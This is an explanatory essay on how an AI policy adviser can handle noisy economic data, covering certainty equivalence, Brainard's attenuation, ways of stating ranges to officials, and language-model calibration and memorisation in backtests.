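Certainty equivalence applies to the best estimate of the gap, which may differ from the published figure. *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules* (Swanson, 2000) shows that a central bank should respond fully to its best estimate, but that this estimate gives a noisy gap less weight. In the opening example, the first published gap is −2. If half of such a gap is usually noise, by the same reasoning as for a first print of job growth, the best estimate is −1. The adviser should act on −1 as if it were certain, which gives 5.0 percent. Halving the published gap is therefore consistent with certainty equivalence. If the published gap is already the best estimate, however, the adviser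 would be wrong to discount it again.

Swanson also shows that as the gap gets noisier, the adviser should rely more on other evidence about slack. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 2 points around a normal level of 0, and each point of the gap moves inflation by half a point relative to what people expected. Other causes move inflation too, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The numbers are invented, and the weights follow from Swanson's formula:

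| Noise in the measured gap | Weight on the measured gap | Weight on surprise inflation | Best estimate if the measured gap is −2 and inflation is 0.5 points above expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.2 |
| 2 points | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.3 |

In the noisier case, the adviser concludes that there is probably little slack, because inflation is higher than expected. Checking the slack estimate against inflation might have helped in 1973, when inflation surged while official figures still showed a large amount of slack.

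### When the effect of a rate change is uncertain

The third condition fails in practice, since nobody knows exactly how much a rate cut will raise output. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that this kind of uncertainty changes the best policy. In the formula above, let k be uncertain, with a standard deviation of s. The average squared gap is now

(g + k × c)² + σ² + s² × c²

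where k now stands for the average effect. A larger cut increases the last term, because it magnifies whatever the adviser has got wrong about k. The best cut becomes

c = −g × k / (k² + s²)

With a gap of −2, an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best cut is 2 / 1.25, or 1.6 points. A cut of 2 points would close the gap on average but leave an average squared gap of 1.0 on top of σ². A cut of 1.6 points would leave output 0.4 percent short on average but lower that average squared gap to 0.8. If the standard deviation were 1, the best cut would be 1 point.

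*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, described the approach as one in which policymakers work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's result to policy over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best, which supports taking a series of small steps rather than one large one.

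Brainard's formula for a more cautious cut assumes that errors about the gap and about k are unrelated. Suppose instead that rate cuts work better when there is more slack than the adviser thinks, with a correlation of −0.8 between k and the gap, and that the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5. The best cut is then 2.6 / 1.25, or about 2.1 points, slightly more than the cut that ignores uncertainty. Swanson notes that when several effects are uncertain, theory doesn't determine whether the central bank should do more or less, and that several simulation studies found the effect to be small. An adviser should shade its recommendation for uncertainty about k only if it has an estimate of s, and it should state how much of the recommendation comes from the shading. Otherwise a committee that is cautious by habit may shade it a second time.

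### Responding to changes in the gap

Another approach is to ignore the level of the gap and respond to how it moves. One such rule is

new rate = old rate + 0.5 × (p − 2) + 0.5 × (change in gap)

If the rate is 4.5 percent, inflation is 3 percent and the gap has gone from −2.5 to −2, the new rate is 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 5.25 percent. If economists later raise both gap estimates by 2 points, the rule still gives 5.25 percent. With this rule, the 6-point error that led to 8 percent inflation under the Taylor rule would do no lasting harm. A steady gap, even a wrong one, does not change the rate, so the rate stops rising only when inflation is back at 2 percent.

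This works because errors in the gap persist. Orphanides and van Norden found that the correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the method. If ρ is this correlation, the error in the quarterly change is √(2 × (1 − ρ)) times the error in the level, or 28 to 63 percent of it. But the true gap also moves slowly, so its quarterly changes are small too. The rule improves quarter-to-quarter accuracy only if the errors are more persistent than the gap itself. It more dependably protects against a large error that lasts for years.

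The rule in changes also assumes that the old interest rate was about right. If the economy gets stuck with a gap of −6 and inflation of 2 percent, the Taylor rule sets the rate 3 points lower than it would with no gap. The rule in changes calls for no move, which would leave millions of people out of work until inflation fell.

Forecasting evidence gives some support for relying less on the level of the output gap. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many revised gaps appeared quite useful for predicting inflation, but the real-time versions did much worse. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy (2008), in *Monetary Policy Evaluation in Real Time*, summarises their result as showing that forecasts from inflation's own past were better on average. An adviser can calculate both the Taylor rule and the rule in changes at every meeting.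 If the first calls for a large cut and the second calls for none, the recommendation depends almost entirely on the level of the gap, and officials should know that.

### Choosing a rate that suits several estimates

An adviser that has several estimates of the gap and no good way to assign probabilities to them can choose the rate whose largest possible error is smallest. If the estimates are −2 and 0, the right rates are 4.5 and 5.5 percent, respectively. A rate of 5.0 percent would be off by at most half a point, while 4.5 or 5.5 percent could be off by a full point.

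This method needs no probabilities, but the two most extreme estimates determine the answer. If somebody adds a gap of −6, however implausible, the right rate for that case is 2.5 percent, and the choice falls from 5.0 to 4.0 percent. The adviser therefore has to decide which estimates are credible, which is a judgment about probability. The method also fails when all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. In 1975 the real-time gaps in the table above ran from −5.9 to −16.2, and the midpoint of −11 was still more than twice the revised gap.

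The choice of rule can matter as much as the gap. In 2009, when the Fed's rate was already close to zero, Taylor calculated that his rule gave 0.5 percent, while Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, got −5.0 percent. Both used inflation of 1 percent. Taylor used a gap of −4 percent, and Rudebusch's calculation implied a gap of −7.7 percent. Putting Rudebusch's gap into Taylor's formula lowers the answer only to about −1.4 percent. Most of the remaining difference arose because Rudebusch gave the gap twice as much weight. An adviser should therefore vary the formula as well as the data. The Fed also couldn't set a rate far below zero, so the economy no longer met the first condition for acting on the best estimate as if it were certain.

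Certainty equivalence also fails when an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other. Martin Feldstein discusses such lopsided risks in *Monetary Policy in an Uncertain Economy* as part of a case-by-case approach based on probabilities. Suppose 4.5 and 5.5 percent are equally likely to be the right interest rate, harm grows with the square of the error, and setting the rate too low does twice as much harm as setting it too high by the same amount. The best choice is then about 5.2 percent instead of 5.0. Officials have to decide how much worse one error is than the other, so the adviser should ask them for that ratio.

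### Waiting for the next release

The adviser can also recommend no change until more data come in. Waiting makes sense if the next release is likely to settle the question and the delay does little damage. When the question depends on the output gap, the next release usually does little to settle it. Orphanides compared the Taylor rule's advice for each quarter, calculated at the time, with its advice for the same quarter calculated a year later. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.67 percentage points, and the largest difference was 1.7 points. Estimates of the gap were still changing a good deal at the end of that year, mainly because the output figures were still being revised. Estimates of potential output were also being revised, and those revisions can grow over later quarters.

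To compare waiting with acting, suppose the interest rate is now 4.0 percent and the committee meets every six or seven weeks. The right rate is equally likely to be 4.5 or 5.5 percent. The loss for each period between meetings is the squared distance between the actual rate and the right one.

| Rate until the next meeting | Cost if 4.5% is right | Cost if 5.5% is right | Average cost | Would the committee have to reverse? |
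|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (wait) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | No |
| 4.5% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
| 5.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes, if 4.5% is right |

Moving to 4.5 percent is better than waiting in every case, because both possible answers are at or above 4.5 and the committee would never have to reverse the move. Moving to 5.0 percent has the smallest average loss but a 50 percent chance of reversal. It would be the best choice if a reversal did no harm, but a reversal might confuse borrowers and weaken confidence in the central bank. If R is the loss from a reversal, in the same units, moving to 5.0 is better than moving to 4.5 only if R is less than 0.5, and better than waiting if R is less than 2.

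More generally, going straight to the best estimate saves the square of its distance from the current rate in every period. Waiting is the better choice if

probability of reversal × R > periods of waiting × (current rate − best estimate)²

The case for waiting depends heavily on how far the current rate is from 5.0. If the current rate were 4.75 instead of 4.0, moving to 5.0 would reduce the loss by only 0.06 a period, and even a small R would justify waiting. At 4.0, waiting causes a large loss, which recurs at every meeting where the new data don't settle the question. Over a year of eight meetings, the total loss would be 10 units on average if the rate were held at 4.0, compared with 4 if it were held at 4.5.

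On December 1, 2026, the November jobs report was three days away. By the same calculation, a three-day delay does less than a tenth as much harm as a delay until the following meeting, so an adviser with no deadline before December 4 should wait for the report. An adviser with a deadline on December 2 should not recommend putting off the decision until the following meeting just because the report is due soon.

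In most cases, the adviser should recommend a step toward a best estimate that already discounts the noise in the gap. The step should be small enough that it would not need reversing under any credible estimate, but the adviser should recommend a larger one if the central bank can easily change course. If credible estimates lie on both sides of the current rate, any step might need reversing, so holding the rate is a sensible recommendation as long as the best estimate is close to it.

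### Revised gaps and deficit targets

Finance ministries use the output gap too. Tax receipts fall and unemployment benefits rise in a slump, so many governments set targets for the structural deficit, which is the deficit the budget would have if output were at potential. Suppose the deficit is 4 percent of GDP, the output gap is estimated at −2 percent, and each point of the gap changes the deficit by 0.5 percent of GDP. The slump then accounts for 1 point of the deficit, and the structural deficit is 3 percent. A government with a limit of 3 percent would not need to cut its deficit. If economists later revise the gap to 0, the structural deficit was actually 4 percent, and the government exceeded its limit by 1 percent of GDP, or $10 billion in a $1 trillion economy. If the government had counted only half of the first estimate of the gap, it would have calculated a structural deficit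 of 3.5 percent.

Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, in *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, measured such revisions in 176 countries from 1990 to 2007. They used International Monetary Fund (IMF) output data and a statistical trend chosen to resemble official estimates. The median estimate of the gap was −0.97 percent at first and −0.22 percent seven years later. About a third of the gaps changed sign. For the United States, the Congressional Budget Office's official estimates and the IMF's each changed sign in 7 of 18 years. Revisions were 30 to 50 percent larger in downturns, when ministries rely on the gap most.

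First estimates therefore tend to exaggerate slack, which makes structural deficits look smaller than they are. With the budget effect of 0.5 used above, the typical bias of about 0.75 points makes the structural deficit look nearly 0.4 percent of GDP too small. An adviser could subtract the average bias, but Grigoli and colleagues found that only a small share of the revisions was predictable, so the correction would be wrong in many individual years.

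Budgets are also harder to reverse than interest rates. A legislature may vote on taxes once a year, and builders can't easily pause work on a hospital until the next GDP release. R in the waiting formula is therefore much larger, which favours measures that expire or can be expanded. Congress, for example, passed the US stimulus of early 2009 shortly before the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised the fall in GDP from 3.8 to 6.2 percent. Waiting a month would have changed the appropriate size of the package but not its direction. An adviser could have recommended passing the first part at once, with further spending to start automatically if unemployment rose above a set level. Unemployment is a better trigger than the output gap because the figures come out within weeks and change little afterwards.

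## Stating the uncertainty to the people who decide

In the June 2025 example, the adviser's final estimate is 108,000 new jobs, with a standard deviation of 43,000. On a bell curve, 80 percent of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the 80 percent range runs from 53,000 to 163,000. The chance that the true figure is below 50,000 is about 9 percent. Officials will know this only if the briefing includes these figures. Manski (2015), an economist who studies policy under uncertainty, notes that statistical agencies usually publish a single number, and that readers may assume it has no error or guess the error themselves.

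### Errors that later data will and won't correct

Manski separates transitory, permanent and conceptual uncertainty. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, for example when the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises GDP. Permanent uncertainty remains even then, for example when households never answer the Census Bureau's questions about their income. Conceptual uncertainty is doubt about what a figure measures. Manski's example is the seasonal adjustment of job figures, where statisticians can reasonably disagree about what counts as the normal seasonal pattern.

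The June job count has transitory, permanent and conceptual uncertainty. The uncertainty from late answers is transitory, since most of them arrive within a month. Sampling error is mostly permanent, because neither late answers nor the yearly benchmark removes much of it from any one month. The uncertainty is also conceptual because the payroll survey counts jobs rather than people. It counts somebody with two jobs twice and leaves out the self-employed.

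Officials should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. They can wait for late survey answers, but waiting won't remove sampling error, so they have to decide despite it. If they doubt that payrolls measure what they care about, they need a different measure, such as the unemployment rate.

The distinction also affects the range. The adviser's noise figure of 60,000 roughly matches the size of past monthly revisions, which reflect only the errors that somebody later corrected. A range built from that figure therefore leaves out most of the permanent error. If the adviser uses the first estimate's full standard error of 82,000 instead, its estimate falls to 96,000 and the 80 percent range becomes 33,000 to 159,000. The chance that the true figure is below 50,000 doubles to 18 percent.

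### Ranges for the past as well as the future

Central banks often show a forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands spreading out around a central line. If the bands begin at the latest published figure, past figures look settled. The Bank of England also draws bands around past GDP growth. Galvão and Mitchell (2022) point out in *Communicating Data Uncertainty* that these bands are almost as wide one quarter back as one quarter ahead.

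Revisions to the first estimate of Britain's yearly growth over the following four years had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. In 2018, the Bank of England's forecast for one quarter ahead had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Uncertainty about a quarter that had already ended was therefore about 70 percent as large as uncertainty about the next one.

Suppose the first estimate of growth is 1.5 percent and officials would act if growth were below 1 percent. A chart that shows uncertainty only around the forecast implies no chance that growth is already below 1 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points for revisions, the chance is about 27 percent. The British revision that raised 2021 growth from 7.6 to 8.7 percent was 1.4 standard deviations, and revisions at least that large in either direction should happen about one time in six. Uncertainty bands around past data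 would have shown the Treasury that a change of this size was quite possible.

The Bank first published its estimates of this error in 2007, when Mervyn King was governor. King is now one of the three leaders of a Federal Reserve task force that is reviewing how the Fed communicates its decisions amid uncertainty, according to the Fed's *Communications* (2026) page.

### How people react to a stated range

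Some researchers think that being open about uncertainty damages trust. Osman and colleagues have argued that the push for transparency about uncertainty in science does more harm than good. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether being open about uncertainty damages trust.

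In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third added that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Averaged over the three topics, trust in the number on a 7-point scale was as follows:

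| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a caveat in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance. A caveat in words caused a large drop of 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

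In an experiment with 1,200 people, putting "estimated" before the number had no effect because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. A range lowered trust in the number when it appeared without the central estimate, but not when it appeared next to it. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less, but a range or caveat affected them much as it affected everyone else.

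The last experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers saw that unemployment had risen from 3.8 percent to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it just as much. The range included the previous figure, so the reported rise may not have happened. The survey had no question about whether readers noticed this.

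The second experiment also suggests that readers often miss what a range means. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some of the 877 participants and doubled it for others, and both groups thought the number about equally uncertain. Few readers know whether plus or minus 71,000 is a lot for British unemployment, so an adviser should add a comparison, such as the typical revision, or convert the range into the probability of something officials care about.

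Galvão and Mitchell tested whether people understand the size of the error in early growth estimates. They surveyed more than 3,000 British adults in November 2018, when the first estimate of yearly growth was 1.5 percent, and 4,201 in August 2020, when it was −21.7 percent. One group in each survey saw only the statistics office's headline. Other groups saw the word "about", a warning about revisions, a 60 percent range, a shaded strip or a bell curve.

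One question asked for the chance that growth was between 1.2 and 1.8 percent or, in 2020, within 0.3 percentage points of −21.7 percent. The correct answer, out of seven options, was about 30 percent. Only about 10 percent of people who saw the headline alone chose it, which is worse than guessing. The range and the bell curve raised this share by 3 to 7 points, so more than four out of five people still got it wrong. If the adviser wants officials to know a probability, it should state it.

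Showing the uncertainty in numbers and pictures helped people judge it in both calm and turbulent times. In 2018, people who saw only the headline tended to give too narrow a range of plausible growth rates, and those who saw the bell curve gave wider ones. In 2020, the headline-only ranges were far too wide, averaging 12.6 percentage points, and people who saw the numerical versions gave narrower ones. The improvements were greatest among people who understood GDP and trusted the statistics office. Among the rest, verbal warnings made estimates of the error less accurate.

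Galvão and Mitchell conclude that stating the uncertainty did not reduce trust in the statistics office. They measured trust indirectly, by asking people why the office revises its figures. About a quarter blamed vested interests, and stating the uncertainty didn't significantly change that. Both teams studied members of the British public reading official statistics. Finance ministers reading advice from an AI system may react differently, but they probably have more practice with ranges.

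### Are a language model's own ranges reliable?

A stated range is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models 1,000 questions with numerical answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search older news articles and had to give a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the answer.

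Every model's ranges were too narrow. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1 percent of answers inside its ranges, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4 with 75.3 percent. The lowest score was 61.5 percent. If errors follow a bell curve, the best model's ranges should have been about 30 percent wider, and the worst model's almost twice as wide.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the models of December 2026 may have narrowed the gap. Asking for a specific level of confidence also helped. GPT-5.4's ranges contained only 68.2 percent of answers when the question didn't specify a level. Ranges were least reliable for large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80 percent of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of answers above 100,000. An adviser may therefore be more overconfident about a gain of 147,000 jobs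 than about growth of 4.3 percent. Asking for job growth in thousands might help, unless the questions with large answers were harder for other reasons.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found a related fault in smaller, older models in *LLMs are Overconfident*. When GPT-4o mini was asked for ranges with a 90, 95 or 99 percent chance of containing the answer, its ranges contained it 63, 59 and 64 percent of the time, so asking for more certainty made little difference. They suggest that a model considers only some of the possible answers each time and ignores the extremes, which would be a serious problem in advice about recessions.

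Probabilities for yes-or-no questions show a similar pattern. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models with higher stated confidence are right more often, but their confidence doesn't fall enough when questions get harder. Chat models without extended reasoning stated their confidence as a multiple of 5 percent for 91.4 percent of their answers. A model that rounds like this couldn't reliably distinguish a 9 percent risk from a 12 percent one, so the 9 percent in the briefing should come from the formula.

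Confident wording is an even weaker guide to accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models, accuracy was roughly the same whether the wording was strong or weak.

### Correcting ranges with past errors

If the adviser keeps a record of its past ranges, it can correct the next one with a method called conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues used it to bring ranges close to the stated 99 percent. Suppose the adviser has given an 80 percent range for job growth in each of the last 19 months:

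1. For each month, it calculates how far the later figure fell outside the range. If the figure fell inside, the result is minus the distance to the nearer end.
2. It sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the result in position 0.8 × (19 + 1), which is the 16th.
4. It adds that amount to both ends of the new range.

If the 16th result is 20,000, the June range of 53,000 to 163,000 becomes 33,000 to 183,000. If it is negative, the old ranges were too wide and the new one is narrower. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it needs enough past results. For a 99 percent range, the position is 0.99 × (n + 1), where n is the number of past results. This exceeds n until there are 99 results, which takes more than eight years of monthly figures. An adviser with three years of records should not offer a 99 percent range with this method.

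Conformal prediction also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. A correction learned from the small revisions to job figures in 2016 would have been far too small in 2021.

An adviser may have only a few years of its own forecasts, while the vintage archives hold decades of revisions. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, shows how to use both. Kuang adds each past forecast error to a forecast of the first published figure, which gives a set of possible first figures. For each one, a regression on past releases predicts the revision from the size of the figure and the month of the year. Adding the predicted revision, with its margin of error, to each possible first figure gives a range for the later figure.

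Kuang tested this on 134 later figures for US inflation. With recent forecast errors weighted more heavily, ranges meant to hold 90 percent of outcomes held 124 of the 134, or 93 percent. A more elaborate model of successive releases also captured 124, but its ranges were about 50 percent wider. Old revisions can mislead when current ones follow a different pattern. In a simulation of such a change, the share of outcomes inside the range fell from 89 to 83 percent. The pattern of US job revisions changed in this way after 2019.

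Kuang's results also show that a very confident claim can be wrong. For June 2025, a forecast implied that core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was slowing by 1.56 percentage points compared with the previous three months. If forecast errors and revisions are unrelated, the chance that inflation was slowing was 98 percent. If they may be related in any way, the chance could be as low as about 92 percent. The revised data showed that inflation had risen by 0.12 points.

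Giving the lower probability would have been more honest, but relying on it can mean rejecting correct claims. For core consumer prices, a rule that required 95 percent probability under every possible relationship kept only five of eleven claims that inflation was slowing, and all six it rejected turned out to be correct. An adviser can instead give both probabilities and state the assumption behind the higher one.

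### A sample briefing

Suppose officials have told the adviser that they would consider a rate cut if job growth were below 50,000. A good briefing in July 2025 could read:

> BLS published a gain of 147,000 jobs for June. Allowing for expected revisions and our contacts' reports, our best estimate is 108,000, with an 80 percent range of 53,000 to 163,000. There is about a 9 percent chance that the true figure is below 50,000, or 18 percent if we include all of the survey's sampling error, most of which later data will not remove. BLS's second estimate, due on August 1, could change our advice. A figure below about 34,000 would bring our estimate under 50,000.

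The 34,000 comes from repeating the weighting with the second estimate in place of the first. The adviser's estimate falls by about 510 for every 1,000 jobs that the published figure falls. On August 1 the published figure was 14,000, which would have lowered the adviser's estimate to about 40,000. Officials would have known four weeks earlier what such a figure meant for the advice. They would also have known that it would come out two days after the Fed's July meeting ended, so they could not wait for it. The 14,000 was far below the 80 percent range, which is a reason to take the 18 percent seriously.

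A bad version is shorter:

> Hiring remains solid. The economy added 147,000 jobs in June, although this figure is uncertain and subject to revision.

| What the bad version leaves out | What this would cause |
|---|---|
| The estimate of 108,000 | Officials act on a figure 39,000 higher than the adviser believes |
| What the contacts reported | Officials can't tell whether the adviser has allowed for the reports, and may count them twice or not at all |
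| The range | Officials guess the error, probably too small in calm times and too large in a crisis |
| The chance of a figure below 50,000 | The word "solid" hides a risk that some officials would want to act on |
| Which errors will remain | Officials may wait for a certainty that never comes |
| The next release and the figure that matters | The cut on August 1 comes as a shock, and officials have no plan for it |

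Van der Bles and colleagues found that vague warnings lower trust without showing how far a number might be wrong, so the general caveat in the bad version makes things worse.

### When officials want one number

Officials may object that a committee has to set one interest rate and needs one number to do it. Members have little time, and a range lets each of them pick the end that suits the opinion they already hold.

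The objection is partly right. A briefing should lead with a single best estimate, and if errors in either direction do equal harm, that estimate may be all the committee needs. But the published 147,000 is the wrong estimate to use, and the right one depends on how much noise the analyst assumes is in the published figure. Manski (2014) complains in *Remarks Related to "Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It"* that analysts often reach exact predictions only through assumptions they can't defend.

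A single number also fails when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that failing to cut rates when job growth is below 50,000 does R times as much harm as cutting when it isn't. Cutting is the better choice if

probability × R > 1 − probability

A cut is justified only if R is more than about 10 at 9 percent, or more than about 5 at 18 percent. A committee that thinks a missed slump is seven times as harmful as a needless cut should therefore hold in the first case and cut in the second. The best estimate is well above 50,000 in both cases, so officials who saw only that estimate would have no reason to cut in either.

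The probabilities also make it harder to pick a convenient end of the range. A member can still argue that 163,000 jobs were added, but the 80 percent range implies only a 10 percent chance that the true figure is that high.

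## Testing the adviser before and during use

Before officials rely on the adviser, they need to know how good its estimates and recommendations are. They can run a backtest, which gives the adviser the data available at a past date, such as November 2008, and compares its forecast with what happened. A backtest can overstate a language model's skill, because the model was trained on text about the 2008 crisis and may recall what happened instead of forecasting it. An ordinary equation avoids this problem, because the tester can fit it using only data from before that date.

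### Why memory spoils a backtest

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu prove that a backtest can't separate a language model's skill from its memory of the outcome, even if the prompt tells the model to ignore later events. If a model is told that it is November 2008 and forecasts a deep recession, it may have reasoned from the data or recalled the recession. A wrong forecast is no more informative, because the model may lack skill or be imitating the forecasts people made at the time.

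Lopez-Lira and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in October 2023, had memorized. They asked it for the first published figure for US job gains in a given month. Its average error rounded to 0.00 percent for the nine years before the cutoff and was 97 percent for the 17 months after it. They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter was above 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for later ones. For the few quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time.

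Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising a text. GPT-4o read an earnings call transcript stripped of names, numbers, places and dates, and correctly identified it as Ethan Allen's for the first quarter of 2018. It also gave the right month and year for 90 percent of undated Wall Street Journal front-page headlines from before its cutoff, compared with 21 percent of later ones. A Beige Book from 2008 contains at least as many clues, so an adviser would probably recognise it even without names and dates.

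### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, look for memory by giving a model the same economic figures under two dates. One prompt says today is May 15, 2005, gives the Fed's interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. The other gives the same figures but says today is February 15, 2030. Both tell the model to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002. A model that obeyed would have no reason to answer the two prompts differently, since both dates are years past that limit.

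Another version of the test moves the limit to May 2005, the date of the real forecast. The model can then use what it knows about the economy of early 2005, but it has no such knowledge of 2030. A difference could therefore come from this extra context or from knowledge of the future. Either would make a backtest misleading, because an adviser today has much less background on the present than on 2005.

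Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia ran both versions on three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used figures from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 answers for each date. All three models failed both versions, whether they forecast interest rates, inflation or growth. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The models mostly identified the start of a recession when given the figures from November 2008, with growth at 0.8 percent and inflation at 3.7 percent, but emphasized inflation more when the same figures were dated 2030.

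The models' explanations often gave no sign of the problem. DeepSeek's reasoning for 2008 was sensible and rarely mentioned anything the model should not have known. A Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 showed the problem more clearly by citing the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Officials can test whether an adviser relies on its memory of past events by moving every date in a past briefing forward by the same number of years. If the recommendation changes, they should not trust the adviser's record for that period. A change doesn't prove that the model used its memory, because it may react to the date itself. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing answers for different future dates, and in most cases these differed much less than the answers for real and fake dates. An unchanged recommendation doesn't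 prove that the model didn't use its memory either.

### Does memory improve the forecasts?

Arunkumar and colleagues also gave models only a date and asked about growth in that quarter. They found that comparing a model with random guessing exaggerates its memory. Given one quarter with growth above 2 percent and one with growth below it, a random guess picks the stronger quarter half the time. Models that could not have known the outcomes were right up to 64 percent of the time, because dates alone carry some hints. The modern models scored between 66 and 83 percent, so part of their lead over guessing did not come from memory.

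Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether memory makes forecasts more accurate. Each model read the Fed's statements and minutes and scored them on questions such as the risk of inflation. They added these scores to a nowcast that used true vintages, and made 150 estimates of GDP growth for 2012 to 2024. For comparison, they used a series of small models, each trained only on text from before the year of the document it read.

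With models that could have seen the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 0.9 percent larger to 3.4 percent smaller, but the test could reliably detect only an improvement of about 9 to 13 percent or more. All of these models did worse than the comparison series when 2021 was left out, and none did when 2020 was left out. The nowcast was also no better than the average of past growth, which made any effect harder to see. Twelve years of quarterly data are therefore too few to show whether memory helped a forecast, and testers do better to measure memory directly.

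### A simulated Federal Reserve committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) backtested interest rate decisions in *FOMC In Silico*. Twelve agents built on GPT-4o play the members of the FOMC. Each agent gets a member's biography and policy leanings, the economic data as published at the time, reports on regional conditions and the Fed's last statement. The agents state their preferred interest rates, discuss the economy and then the rate, and vote on the chair's proposal.

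Across 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, the simulated interest rate differed from the real one by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Fed usually moves its rate in steps of 25 basis points. The result is less impressive than it looks because Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the actual rate before every meeting, and the Fed left its rate unchanged at 144 of them. The table gives the average error in basis points.

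| Method | All 218 meetings | The 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Same agents' opinions, combined by a voting formula without discussion | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Predicting no change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 |

The simulation is clearly useful when the Fed moves. Discussion made the agents agree more but no more accurate, so an adviser would probably gain little from a debate among copies of itself.

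GPT-4o could recall the decision at 97.2 percent of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that this recall did not drive the results, because the average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the training cutoff and 9.1 for the 22 after it, and nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. In March 2020, for example, the simulated cut was about two-thirds of a percentage point too small.

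The large errors are good evidence that the agents were not simply copying remembered decisions, although a model might remember the direction of a decision and still understate its size. The comparison before and after the cutoff is weaker evidence. The reported test implies a standard error of about 2 basis points for the difference, so a true gap of 5 basis points would be compatible with the data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe this small-sample problem, in which a short period after the cutoff can't rule out a substantial effect of memory.

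Forecasts recorded in advance avoid the problem. In April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a small cut at that month's meeting and a small rise in June, but the Fed held its rate both times. A corrected version of the software gets both meetings right, but they ran it after the decisions. For meetings from July 2026 onwards, they planned to store each forecast publicly about a week ahead, which would give only four observations by the end of the year.

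Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, points to another limit in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*. An earlier run of 215 meetings had an average error of 9.1 basis points, but Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy was much lower in an unconditional test, where the simulated rate isn't reset to the actual rate and an error at one meeting carries into the next. The slides don't say how far accuracy fell. At the 13 meetings of 2022 and 2023, the simulated rate was on average 15.8 basis points too low, even though it started from the actual rate each time. If those errors had simply added up, the rate would have ended about 2 percentage points too low, though the agents would probably have partly caught up as they saw inflation stay high.

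Resetting the adviser to the actual interest rate before each meeting is realistic, because an adviser in real use always knows the current rate. But the reset can hide a consistent bias in the advice, because the real committee corrects the error before the next meeting.

### Why matching past decisions is not good advice

Kazinnik and Sinclair want to model how the committee behaves, so matching its decisions is the right goal for them. An adviser is supposed to recommend good policy, but one that matched every Fed decision of the 1970s would have scored perfectly on that test while inflation rose above 10 percent.

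The score also depends on who sat on the committee. Kazinnik and Sinclair gave three simulated committees the same data, with unemployment rising and inflation stuck above 3 percent. Replacing four of the twelve members with officials who favoured higher rates led to a rate of 4.06 percent by the end of the year, compared with 2.38 percent when the replacements favoured lower rates. An adviser that learned to match either committee would have learned its members' preferences as well as their economics.

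In 2022 the simulation raised rates by about 50 basis points at meetings where the Fed raised them by 75. The backtest counts this as an error, but it can't show which choice was better for jobs and prices. Testers should therefore score what they can check against later data, mainly the estimates of jobs, growth and inflation and the ranges around them. They can then assess whether the recommendation follows from those estimates and officials' stated preferences.

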